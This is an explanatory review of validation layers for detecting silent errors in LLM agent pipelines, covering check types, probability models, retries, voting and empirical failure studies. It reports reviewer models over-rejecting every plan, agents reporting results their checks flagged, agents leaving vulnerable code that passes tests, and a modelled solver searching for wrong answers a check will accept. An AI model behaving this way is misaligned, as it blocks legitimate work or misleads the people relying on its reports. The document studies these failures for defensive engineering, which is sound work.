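# Validation layers for detecting hidden errors in LLM agent pipelines

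## Silent errors and what a validation layer is

An agent pipeline is a sequence of steps in which large language models, often using tools such as a search engine or a command line, each work on the output of the previous step. (A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to write a response to the text it receives.) A handoff is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. Conventional software also has handoffs, but programmers decide in advance the form and meaning of most of the data passed there. In an agent pipeline, most of that data is text or numbers written by a model, and a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

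A silent error is a wrong result or effect that raises no error signal, so the pipeline continues and later steps build on it. A validation layer is a set of checks that the designer adds to the pipeline to turn silent errors into visible signals. A verifier is whatever runs a check, whether ordinary code or another model.

### A wrong figure in four steps

Suppose a pipeline has to report how fast a company grew in 2025. A table row in the company's annual report lists revenue, in millions, as 40.0 for 2024, 46.0 for 2025, and a forecast of 52.0 for 2026.

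1. **Extract.** A model reads the annual report, looks in the wrong column and returns 52.0 as revenue for 2025.
2. **Compute.** The next step compares 52.0 with 40.0 and returns growth of 30%. The true figure is 15%.
3. **Write.** A model writes a page about a company whose revenue rose by 30%.
4. **Approve.** Another model reads the page, confirms that 52.0 is 30% more than 40.0, finds the prose clear and approves it.

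All four steps finished. Steps 2 and 3 worked as designed on the input they received, and step 4 made a real check. Exposing the mistake would require rereading the annual report, which no step does.

Real runs go wrong in a similar way. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) gave a small language model questions that take four linked look-ups to answer. For one question, the model had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. The first look-up correctly placed the birth in Guadalajara, Mexico. The second wrongly returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia, and the third, working from Caviglia, returned James Cook. Each result was non-empty, of the expected type, free of tool errors and present in a retrieved paragraph, so each passed every check on its own step. In this case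 the fourth look-up searched until its budget ran out, so the user received no false answer.

### Success, clean failure, silent error

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, sorts what can happen to an agent's action into three outcomes. The sorting works because he fixes the correct effect, T, before anything runs, and then compares it with the effect R that the action really has:

- **Success:** R matches T.
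- **Clean failure:** the system refuses the action, or the action has no effect, and the agent learns of it and can retry.
- **Silent error** (Althoubi writes "silent failure"): the action takes effect, R differs from T, and no signal appears.

If step 1 of the example had failed to open the annual report, that would have been a clean failure, meaning one that somebody can notice and react to. Althoubi gives an example of a silent error from code editing. An agent orders a replacement of lines 40 to 52 in a file that has since shifted by one line, and the edit overwrites the wrong lines but reports success. If the agent had quoted the old code instead of giving line numbers, an outdated quotation would have matched nothing and the edit would have failed cleanly. The form in which a step expresses its output therefore partly determines whether a mistake can be noticed at all.

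Ordinary monitoring is good at detecting obvious failures. A crash log records that a program ended abnormally, and a status code, the number a web server attaches to each response, records whether the exchange of messages worked. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve language models, describes a failure that this monitoring misses. An intermediate server drops an important user message, the model answers without it and makes something up, and the answer returns as well-formed JSON, a standard data format. The status codes show no problem. A format check would not have caught the error in the invented example either, because 52.0 is a valid number.

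*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, classifies crash detection as an "implicit" check. Implicit checks work on nearly any program because they need no knowledge of what the program is for. For the same reason, they can't detect that a value like 52.0 is wrong, since that depends on what the step was supposed to find.

Tests written for a particular system do contain such knowledge, but only about the cases their writers thought of. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests (tests of single pieces of code) and 827 further rule checks. People found about 70% of its silent failures by looking at the output, while the tests kept passing through most incidents. This is one system, described by one independent researcher, but *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports 170 confirmed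 silent failures in 1,030 traces (recorded runs) from seven agent frameworks.

### Three kinds of check

The most direct remedy is to compare the figure with the annual report. The report serves as an objective reference anchor, or reference for short, which is something independent of any model's opinion that can confirm or contradict a claim or an action, such as a source document, a database record, a parser, or a test. In the example, a few lines of code could open the table, read the "Revenue" cell for "2025", and find 46.0 instead of the 52.0 that step 1 returned. This is a deterministic check, meaning that ordinary code runs it and produces the same result for the same input.

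It matters exactly what the code compares because, as Afoud and Wu write, "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". A check that only searched the annual report for the number 52.0 would miss the error, since 52.0 appears there under the forecast. Caviglia passed in the same way, by appearing in a retrieved paragraph.

Adversarial verification is review by a model instructed to find reasons to reject the work. The approving model in step 4 saw only the finished page. An adversarial reviewer would also receive the annual report and instructions to refute the 30% claim. It might well detect that 52.0 belongs to another year, but it might also misread the table exactly as the first model did. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce, which is an obvious risk when both are copies of one model. The opposite risk is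 over-rejection, which can occur even without instructions to find fault. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a reviewing model rejected all five plans it saw, repeatedly on the grounds that a plan did not guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan could do.

A structured decision output replaces a reviewer's free text ("Looks good, well written") with fixed fields that code can read. In the example, these could be a decision (approve, reject or unverified), the evidence, and a status showing whether the page may be published. The evidence field would have to contain the exact table cell that supports the figure. The reviewer can abstain by choosing "unverified" when the evidence is inconclusive.

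Fields alone verify nothing, since a model can fill in "approve" and make up the evidence. They become useful when code looks up the cited cell and changes an unsupported approval to "unverified". *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system that uses a similar rule. A model looks for faults in an agent's output and must quote its evidence verbatim. Code discards any quotation that does not appear in the material, and an accusation with no evidence left becomes "clean". That default makes sense for a monitor that would otherwise raise unfounded alarms, but it would be wrong for step 4, where the approval needs support.

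### Noticing, locating, correcting and stopping

Saying that a check "caught" an error can mean four different things. Noticing means that some signal appears, such as a mismatch between 52.0 and 46.0. Locating means tracing the fault to the step that introduced it. A reviewer who remarks at the end that 30% seems high has noticed a problem but not located it, whereas a comparison at the first handoff does both. Correcting means producing the right figure and redoing the steps that depended on it, here steps 2 and 3. Stopping means that the page does not go out.

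Detecting an error can be almost useless if the agent can still report the faulty result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports on agents that query outside data services, some of which return wrong counts with no error message. A judge model that was given the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent reported the suspect count anyway in 77.4% of the flagged runs. A plain warning did only somewhat better, at 64.4%. The rate of wrong answers stayed close to the 74.0% of an agent with no protection. The outcome depended much less on the model when the surrounding program decided what to do with a result that failed the check.

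A gate is a check that can stop work from passing to the next step. Afoud and Wu use the word more narrowly, for deterministic checks. In their design, a controlling program enforces every verdict, so the model that produced the work cannot treat it as optional. They also borrow from the V-model, a software engineering scheme that pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope, so that a rejection shows the level at which the fault entered.

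In their pilot, deterministic checks rejected work 24 times, but only eight of those rejections led to a correction. A correction here means that a retry gave a different answer that the checks accepted, and that answer can still be wrong.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A check's catch rate, also called recall or detection rate, is the share of real errors that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of correct work that it flags. Althoubi measured both for a deterministic checker of shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to operate a computer. The counts for invalid commands below are calculated from his published rate and rounded.

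| | Flagged | Passed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid commands | about 7,610 | about 334 | 7,944 | catch rate 95.8% |
| Valid commands | 198 | 1,788 | 1,986 | false-alarm rate 10.0% |

Neither number means much without the other. Althoubi points out that a checker that refuses every command has a catch rate of 100% but is useless.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many commands are invalid. Four fifths of these commands were invalid by design, so 97.5% of the alarms were correct. If both rates held in a pipeline where 5% of commands are invalid, the same checker would flag about 48 of the 50 bad commands in every 1,000 and about 95 of the 950 good ones. About two in three alarms would then be false, and an operator who faces so many false alarms every day may well stop reading them.

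### Where the ideas come from

Software testers worked on these problems long before language models existed. A check at a handoff derives directly from the assertion, a statement that must be true whenever a program reaches a certain point. The computer tests the assertion as the program runs. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who wanted the developer and the tester to be different people and suggested that they communicate through assertions.

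The more general notion is the test oracle, a term that first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978 and means any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr and colleagues write an oracle as a function $D$ that accepts or rejects a behaviour $a$, and compare it with an ideal oracle $G$ that always gives the right answer. $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, so it misses no errors. It is complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, meaning that it accepts everything correct, so it raises no false alarms. An oracle cannot in general be both, and $G$ is available only in trivial cases. Barr and colleagues also let $D$ be undefined for some behaviours, which roughly corresponds to an "unverified" verdict.

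When there is no reference to compare with, one old approach is to have separate teams write the same program and take a vote among the outputs. This method, called N-version programming, assumes that separate teams make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. They ran each program on a million inputs. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as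 comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because of rounding.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Combining versions still improved reliability on average, but the agents' mistakes also coincided far more often than independent mistakes would. Among the Pascal programs, there were 426 joint failures according to Shape of Code, where independence predicts 6. The same problem arises when a second model is used to check the first.

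### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can establish what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption holds. The arithmetic behind N-version programming was correct, but it depended on different programmers' mistakes being independent, and they were not.

Wu's incidents occurred in systems in use, and no experimenter chose them. But a record of incidents contains only the errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it cannot be used to calculate a catch rate. It can still suggest which checks would have been relevant. Of 24 labelled incidents in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, only 3 were clearly of a kind that a checker reading the system's output could detect.

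In fault injection, experimenters plant known errors, so they know how many there are and where, and can calculate the fraction that a validation layer catches. But planted errors may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own. Althoubi, for example, made his invalid commands by altering valid ones.

To learn whether a check improves the final result, one has to run the same tasks with and without it and change nothing else. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the agent without checks never produced an answer, while the best version with checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs. But that version also had loop controls, such as a block on repeating the same action, and Afoud and Wu say they cannot credit the difference to verification. None of the pilot's 47 runs on five questions ended in a silent error, so the pilot did not test the hypothesis about silent errors that had motivated it.

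Finally, researchers can test the checker itself on cases with known answers. This measures its catch rate and false-alarm rate on those cases, and it is the only way to find out whether a reviewing model can be trusted. It does not show whether the pipeline will act on the verdict, and the agents that kept reporting flagged counts are a reason not to assume that it will.

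## What probability theory says about adding checks

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, all of which must be right for the result to be right, and each step is right with probability $p$. If errors are independent, the run succeeds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, a ten-step run succeeds about 60% of the time. At $p = 0.99$, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

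Nearly every result below assumes independence somewhere, but *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold without it. A run cannot be more reliable than its least reliable step, and its chance of failing cannot exceed the sum of the steps' chances of failing. For ten steps that are each 95% reliable, independence gives a 60% chance of success, but without that assumption the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It would be 50% if no run ever contained two mistakes, and 95% if all ten steps went wrong in the same runs.

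### When a check helps and when it does harm

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) models a check after every step with four probabilities. Two are the catch rate $c$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. The fix rate $r$ is the chance that the system repairs a flagged error. The breakage rate $b$ is the chance that an attempted correction after a false alarm ruins correct work.

A step can now end up right in two ways. It may have been right from the start, with probability $p$, and have survived the check. Only a false alarm followed by a damaging correction can spoil it, and that happens with probability $fb$, so this route contributes $p(1-fb)$. Or the step was wrong, the check flagged it and the repair worked, which contributes $(1-p)cr$. Together:

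$$p' = p(1-fb) + (1-p)cr$$

The run now succeeds with probability $(p')^n$. The check helps only if $p'$ is larger than $p$, which means that

$$(1-p)cr > pfb$$

On the left are the errors that the check removes, on the right the errors that it creates. Here are two invented checks, each applied to ten steps at $p = 0.95$:

| | $c$ | $r$ | $f$ | $b$ | Errors removed per step | Errors created per step | Ten steps all right |
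|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | | | | | | | 60% |
| Careful check | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.6% | 0.95% | 79% |
| Clumsy check | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 36% |

The clumsy check finds two errors in five and wrongly flags one good step in five, as one might expect from a reviewer with a vague prompt. It does so much damage because good steps outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one, so it has far more chances to break a good step than to fix a bad one.

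For the same reason, a check that helps one model can harm a better one. When the model is right 99% of the time, the careful check has a fifth as many errors to repair and slightly more good steps to disturb, so it lowers ten-step success from 90% to 88%. This check breaks even at about $p = 0.986$ and does harm above that. A team that upgrades its model but keeps the same check could get worse results than if it had removed the check.

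If $f$ or $b$ is zero, the check cannot do harm. By Dastidar's figures, a spreadsheet check in a commercial agent meets this condition, with a catch rate of only about 0.20 but no false alarms. The formula also implies that a good check helps more on long chains. Over fifty steps, the careful check would raise success from 8% to 30%. Dastidar offers this as a hypothesis, because the data from the commercial agent do not test it.

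### Stopping a run, and catching an error late

The formula counts only correct results, so it assigns no value to stopping a bad run without repairing it, although that is much of what a validation layer is for. Suppose every flag from the careful check ends the run. Correct results fall from 60% to 36%, since one good step in twenty now triggers a stop, while silent errors fall from 40% to less than 7%. The other 58% or so of runs end in a visible stop, and slightly more than half of those stops are false alarms. An accountant who can settle a stopped report in two minutes would probably accept this trade, but it may not suit a pipeline that runs overnight with nobody watching.

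The formula also gives each error one chance of being caught, at the step that made it. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, assume nearly the opposite. Their check examines what a step inherits, so an error that slips through one handoff can still be caught at the next. Let $m_t$ be the chance that the input to step $t$ is wrong, $g$ the chance that a step makes a new error, and $\rho$ the chance that the check catches an inherited error and removes it. Then

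$$m_{t+1} = g + (1-g)(1-\rho)m_t$$

and the share of wrong results settles at $g/(g+\rho-g\rho)$, however long the chain. With $g = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.8$ it settles at about 6%. Compare the one-chance formula with the same catch rate, perfect repairs and no false alarms. There, 10% of runs are wrong after ten steps and 63% after a hundred.

The gap between those figures depends on whether later checks can still detect an earlier error. In the Sebastian Cabot example they could not, because no check on the third look-up tested whether the second had been right.

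### How much an acceptance is worth

Whoever receives accepted work wants to know how much of it is still wrong. The easiest way to calculate this is with odds. If 90% of the work is right, the odds that a given item is right are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds after a check has accepted the item:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

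The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which in the terms used here equals $(1-f)/(1-c)$. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. One acceptance moves the odds from 9 to about 43, and a second acceptance from an independent check multiplies them by 4.75 again. Aksu calls this the verification odds law. In counts, starting with 1,000 items:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
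|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepted by one check | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Accepted by a second, independent check | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Accepted by a second check that always agrees with the first | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

Two checks are independent if the wrong items that pass the first are no harder for the second to catch than other wrong items. Real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere between independence and missing all the same errors. If the second check caught only half of the 20 errors that passed the first, about 1.2% of the accepted work would be wrong.

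The catch rate affects the share of accepted work that is correct far more than the false-alarm rate does. Eliminating false alarms would raise the likelihood ratio only from 4.75 to 5, while raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would double it to 9.5. A check with a likelihood ratio of 1 accepts correct and incorrect work equally often, so its approval is no evidence that the work is correct, however many times the check is repeated.

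Aksu also proves that checks that all use the same evidence cannot, even combined, beat the best decision that evidence allows. A second reading can still help if the first was careless, but in the revenue example, ten more reviewers of the finished page would not help, because nothing on it reveals the true figure for 2025.

### Retrying until the check accepts

Many pipelines discard rejected work and have the model try again until something passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the error rate of the accepted result and the average number of attempts needed. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that one attempt is wrong, $c$ the chance that a wrong attempt is rejected, and $f$ the chance that a right one is rejected. An attempt is then accepted with probability $s = (1-\varepsilon)(1-f) + \varepsilon(1-c)$, where the first term covers right attempts and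 the second covers wrong ones. If every attempt is an independent draw, the accepted result is wrong with probability $\varepsilon(1-c)/s$, and reaching it takes $1/s$ attempts on average.

With a 10% error rate and the check from the table, 2.3% of accepted outputs are wrong and each step takes an average of 1.14 attempts. Over ten steps, the chance that every step is correct rises from 35% to 79%. Requiring two independent acceptances per step raises it to 95%, with about 12 attempts and 25 checks in total. The single-check result fits the compounding formula with a fix rate of 97.7% and a breakage rate of 2.3%, because a new output that passes is equally likely to be correct whether it replaces bad work or good.

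False rejections therefore mostly add time and expense here. Suppose a stricter reviewer catches 90% of errors but also rejects half of all good work. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, barely above 4.75, so the share of accepted work that contains errors hardly changes. But each step takes 2.2 attempts, nearly twice as many as before. With a reviewer like the one in Afoud and Wu's pilot, which rejected every plan it saw, the loop would never end.

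Checks and retries also leave less money for the work itself. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a pipeline in which each handoff has a fixed budget of tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers charge for model use. The budget has to cover a summary, the next agent's work, the check and one retry. Checking is worthwhile if work done on the reduced budget, with its check and retry, fails no more often than unchecked work that gets those extra tokens, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a check is worth adding.

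The benefit of adding a check depends mostly on the assumption that attempts are independent, and that assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the 10% error rate means that the model always succeeds on nine steps in ten and always fails on the tenth. A reviewing model whose verdict varies between attempts will reject the wrong answer four times out of five, but the pipeline will retry until one is accepted. This takes five attempts on average, and the final error rate is 10%, the same as without the check. A deterministic check does better if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. It rejects that answer every time, so the pipeline reaches its retry limit and stops with a failure instead of accepting the error.

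Some steps are harder than others for real models. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of modular arithmetic and found that the rate of wrong samples varied so much from one state of the chain to another that a single error rate could not describe it.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows this effect in programming tasks, where the check is a set of unit tests. Some wrong programs pass the tests, and generating more programs doesn't make that less likely, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing is used. On two standard collections of short problems, whose tests cover only part of the required behaviour, weaker models were more prone to these false passes. This fits the odds form, since a weaker model starts from worse odds. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that point the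 harm from wrong programs that passed outweighed the gain from right ones.

### Voting, and a million steps without an error

Voting needs only several answers to the same question, without a reference or a reviewer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a voting-based system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The goal of this puzzle is to move a tower of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. At one error per thousand moves, a model working without correction has practically no chance of getting every move right.

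For each move, MAKER draws answers from the model until one answer is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. To simplify the calculation, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to a single rival. If the right answer has probability $p > 0.5$ on each draw, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

This is equivalent to the odds form, because each vote of lead multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$. At one error per thousand draws, requiring a lead of two votes would complete the whole puzzle without a mistake about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would do so about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million steps is feasible.

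The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with $k = 3$. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return a single move and the resulting position. The system discarded any answer that ran past about 750 tokens or broke the required format, and sampled another. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

That result comes from one run on a puzzle that a short program can solve, with the strategy already in the prompt. The arithmetic would apply to other work only if it divides into steps so small that the right answer is the most likely one and two right answers look identical. If each call has to make several moves, two answers match only if all their moves match, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. A step like "write a paragraph about the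 company's growth" has no single right answer for the votes to converge on.

Errors were mostly independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs had no error in common. If errors were independent in the full task, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more when they accepted long answers, especially if they also repaired malformed answers instead of discarding them. Apparently, whatever causes a malformed answer also tends to cause a wrong move. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, and they could not identify why.

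If a question leads the model to make the same mistake every time, voting confirms the mistake. If the model read the wrong column of the revenue table in most of its attempts, MAKER's rule would select 52.0 with high confidence. Aksu shows that shared errors quickly reduce the benefit of extra votes. If any two voters' errors have correlation $\gamma$, then $n$ voters are no more reliable than $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent ones, and this number never exceeds $1/\gamma$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Correlations between different models can be much higher. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports values of 0.53 to 0.69, and at 0.53 any number of voters is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

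When an informative check exists, it is usually more efficient than voting. In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55% of the time. Five independent acceptances, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, bring the error below one in a thousand. Under the bound Aksu uses for voting, it takes about 1,400 votes to guarantee the same error rate.

### Where to spend a limited number of checks

One obvious way to reduce the number of verifier calls is to let several workers vote and send only the close votes to a verifier. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) tests this idea in an exact model with nine workers who answer yes or no. Usually, each worker errs independently 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, the workers share a failure, such as a misleading source they all read, and most of them err. The verifier errs 2% of the time in both situations,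 and its verdict replaces the majority's. Without checks, the majority is wrong in just under 12% of cases.

Krishnamaneni compares three ways of allocating the same number of checks: checking cases where the vote split 5–4 or 6–3, picking cases at random, and ranking cases by how much a check would reduce the expected error.

| Worker error during a shared failure | Cases checked | Final error, close votes | Final error, random | Final error, ranked |
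|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 24% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In the lower row, checking close votes is worse than checking votes chosen at random. When a shared failure misleads 90% of the workers, all nine often give the same wrong answer, so 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 10% in the upper row. The ranked rule then checks unanimous votes first. To use that rule, a team would need to know how often its unanimous votes are wrong. It can learn this only by sampling them and establishing the right answers, even in cases nobody doubts.

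A verifier that relies on the same misleading source is even worse. Krishnamaneni also models one that is always wrong during a shared failure. With worker error at 80%, checking every case gives 11.8% errors, slightly more than the 11.6% without any checks. Checking only the 5–4 votes lowers the error to 10.4%.

Anand and Singh ask which of several checks, at different prices, to use. In their model it is worth moving to a dearer check if the extra price is no more than

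$$\lambda(1-g)\mu\,\Delta\rho$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of passing an error on, $\mu$ the chance that the input is wrong and $\Delta\rho$ the improvement in catch rate. If an error costs as much as 100 basic checks, 10% of inputs are wrong and steps make new errors 5% of the time, then 20 extra points of catch rate are worth at most 1.9 basic checks. The factor $1-g$ appears because a check on the input is wasted whenever the step itself goes on to make a new error.

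Anand and Singh also consider a lightweight check that depends on a tool, such as a program that runs tests, which can deteriorate unnoticed. The pipeline can only estimate how likely the tool is to be faulty from a noisy signal, such as an unusual number of mismatches. If the deterioration affects only this check, and not how often the agents make mistakes, the best policy uses the check while that probability is low. Above some threshold, it switches to the alternative with the lowest total loss, counting both the resources used for checking and the errors that get through. That alternative may be no check at all. In simulations, adapting to the signal gained nothing when the signal was uninformative or when one option was best whether or not the tool worked. Anand and Singh stress that these simulations are synthetic and are not evidence about deployed systems.

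A pipeline need not check every step either. It can check every $k$ steps and return to the last accepted point after a rejection. A smaller $k$ means spending more on checks but less on repeated work. For a check that never errs and costs as much as $c_v$ model calls, Zhao and colleagues find that the best interval is roughly $\sqrt{c_v/\varepsilon}$ when the error rate $\varepsilon$ is low and the check is not too expensive. With a 5% error rate and a check that costs as much as one call, their exact formula gives about four steps. They tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic chains, using ordinary code as the errorless check. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 and 16 calls, the cheapest of the intervals they tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as the formula predicted.

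### Where the assumptions fail

The simple compounding formula also predicted the success rate quite well in that arithmetic task. Zhao and colleagues forecast that 44.8% of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did. However, the steps were all of one kind, and most pipelines are less uniform.

The chance of success is exactly the product of the chances that each step is right given that all earlier steps were right, even if step errors are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the usual shortcut, multiplying the steps' average success rates, can give a different answer. The correct factors are also harder to estimate, because only runs in which all earlier steps were right provide data about a late step. Direct measurements from deployed agents are scarce. The study reports a small positive correlation between step errors in one of four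 conditions, where reasoning steps shared a context.

Multiplying single-step success rates can be far too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents completed segments of work with software services, both singly and in chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, which predicts 35% success over twenty, but it passed 72.7% of the twenty-segment chains. Part of the gap comes from grading, since a chain could pass without meeting every intermediate requirement that counted against a single segment. The rest may be real competence. An argument for validation layers that starts from 35% will therefore overstate how many failures there are to prevent.

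*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models were no less susceptible. The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. It makes no difference to *p^n*, since the run has already failed at the first mistake, but it matters once a pipeline tries to recover. Where the effect occurs, correcting a wrong answer but leaving it in the context may still make later mistakes more likely. MAKER avoided the problem by passing each call the current position and the last move, with no history of failed attempts. In the simple model of a spreading error in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, long-run survival depends mainly on how often the system detects a mistake and recovers from it.

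The formulas also treat work as either right or wrong. A page with a correct growth figure but a misleading explanation of it fits neither category well, and Anand and Singh say their model leaves out partly wrong work.

A check's catch rate may change once the check is in use. It is fixed in every formula above, but an agent that learns why its work was rejected can adjust the next attempt to satisfy the check without fixing the error. Aksu models the extreme case, a solver that searches for wrong answers the check will accept. If it finds enough of them, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and acceptance is no longer evidence that an answer is correct, however well the check caught ordinary mistakes. According to Aksu, proof checkers and type systems (a programming language's rules for rejecting operations on the wrong kind of data) withstand such a search, while learned scoring models and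 shallow rules of thumb often do not.

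## What recorded runs and systems in use show

Much of the research on how agents fail refers to MAST, a classification that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They read traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's specification, misalignment between agents, and verification that missed a problem. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports that these groups made up 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% of failures in just over 200 traces. Wu cites a version of MAST with more than 1,600 traces, so Liu's shares probably come from an early version, and they describe models from 2025 or before. The 21.30% figure also understates how often checking failed, because the failures in the other two groups got past whatever checks the systems had.

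It is hard to tell how many of the MAST failures were silent. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* describes them as visible failures, such as crashes or unfinished tasks, but Wu also includes wrong answers. A benchmark grader can mark a wrong answer as a failure because it has an answer key, but the same answer would raise no signal in a deployed pipeline.

### How many failures are silent

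In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated silent failures from explicit ones. They assembled 12 multi-agent systems, mostly from the official examples of popular frameworks, and ran each at least 20 times. Their breakdown of failures comes from a part of the study that covers only three of the systems, all general-purpose problem solvers, although they label the totals "all experiments". They ran the three on six lightweight models from Google and OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

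| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Output missing something or too vague | 47.61% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% |
| Empty answer | 15.96% |
| Program exception | 6.38% |
| Timeout | 1.86% |
| Other | 0.54% |

Ma and colleagues report that 75.17% of failures were silent. This evidently refers to the first two rows, which add up to 75.27%, so one of the figures is slightly wrong. A failure can be silent in this sense without being convincing. Nearly half of all failures were answers that lacked something the task required, which an attentive reader might well notice but a program that checks only for error messages would not.

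GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models under test, labelled the failures while the systems ran. Ma and colleagues then gave three other models the final response, the correct answer and the same list of categories. These judges often agreed on whether a response was right but disagreed on the type of failure. In one case, a system apologised and said its tools could not determine a politician's country. One judge called this an empty answer and another called it a wrong fact. The failure counts as explicit under the first label and silent under the second, so the 75.17% depends partly on who does the labelling. By the definitions used here, it was a clean failure, since the user learned that the question was still open. Ma and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with examples and a chart but don't measure agreement, so readers cannot put a margin of error on the headline figure.

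The share of errors that are silent also depends on the model. When uncertain, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing, whereas GPT-4o-mini tended to return a wrong name or fact. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to GPT-4o-mini could therefore raise the silent share even if accuracy stayed the same.

Checking caused some of the explicit failures. In one of the three systems, an agent repeatedly found the right answer, but the agent in charge of the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. Theory predicts this kind of endless retry loop when a reviewer raises too many false alarms.

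### Insecure code that passes its tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* looks for silent errors among runs that seemed to succeed. The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each task asked for secure code or for the repair of a known security hole. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output, which then went through four levels of checking:

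1. Does the code parse?
2. Does it pass the available functional checks, including tests?
3. Does Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, find a serious one?
4. Does the code combine input from a user with a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command? A formula turns such signs into a risk score.

Code that passed the first two levels but failed the third or fourth counted as a possible silent failure. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates. The other 82, about a third of the total, were false alarms from the deterministic checks.

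In one confirmed case, the task was to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In 82 of the 170 cases, including this one, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 others it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it built a defence that an attacker could get around.

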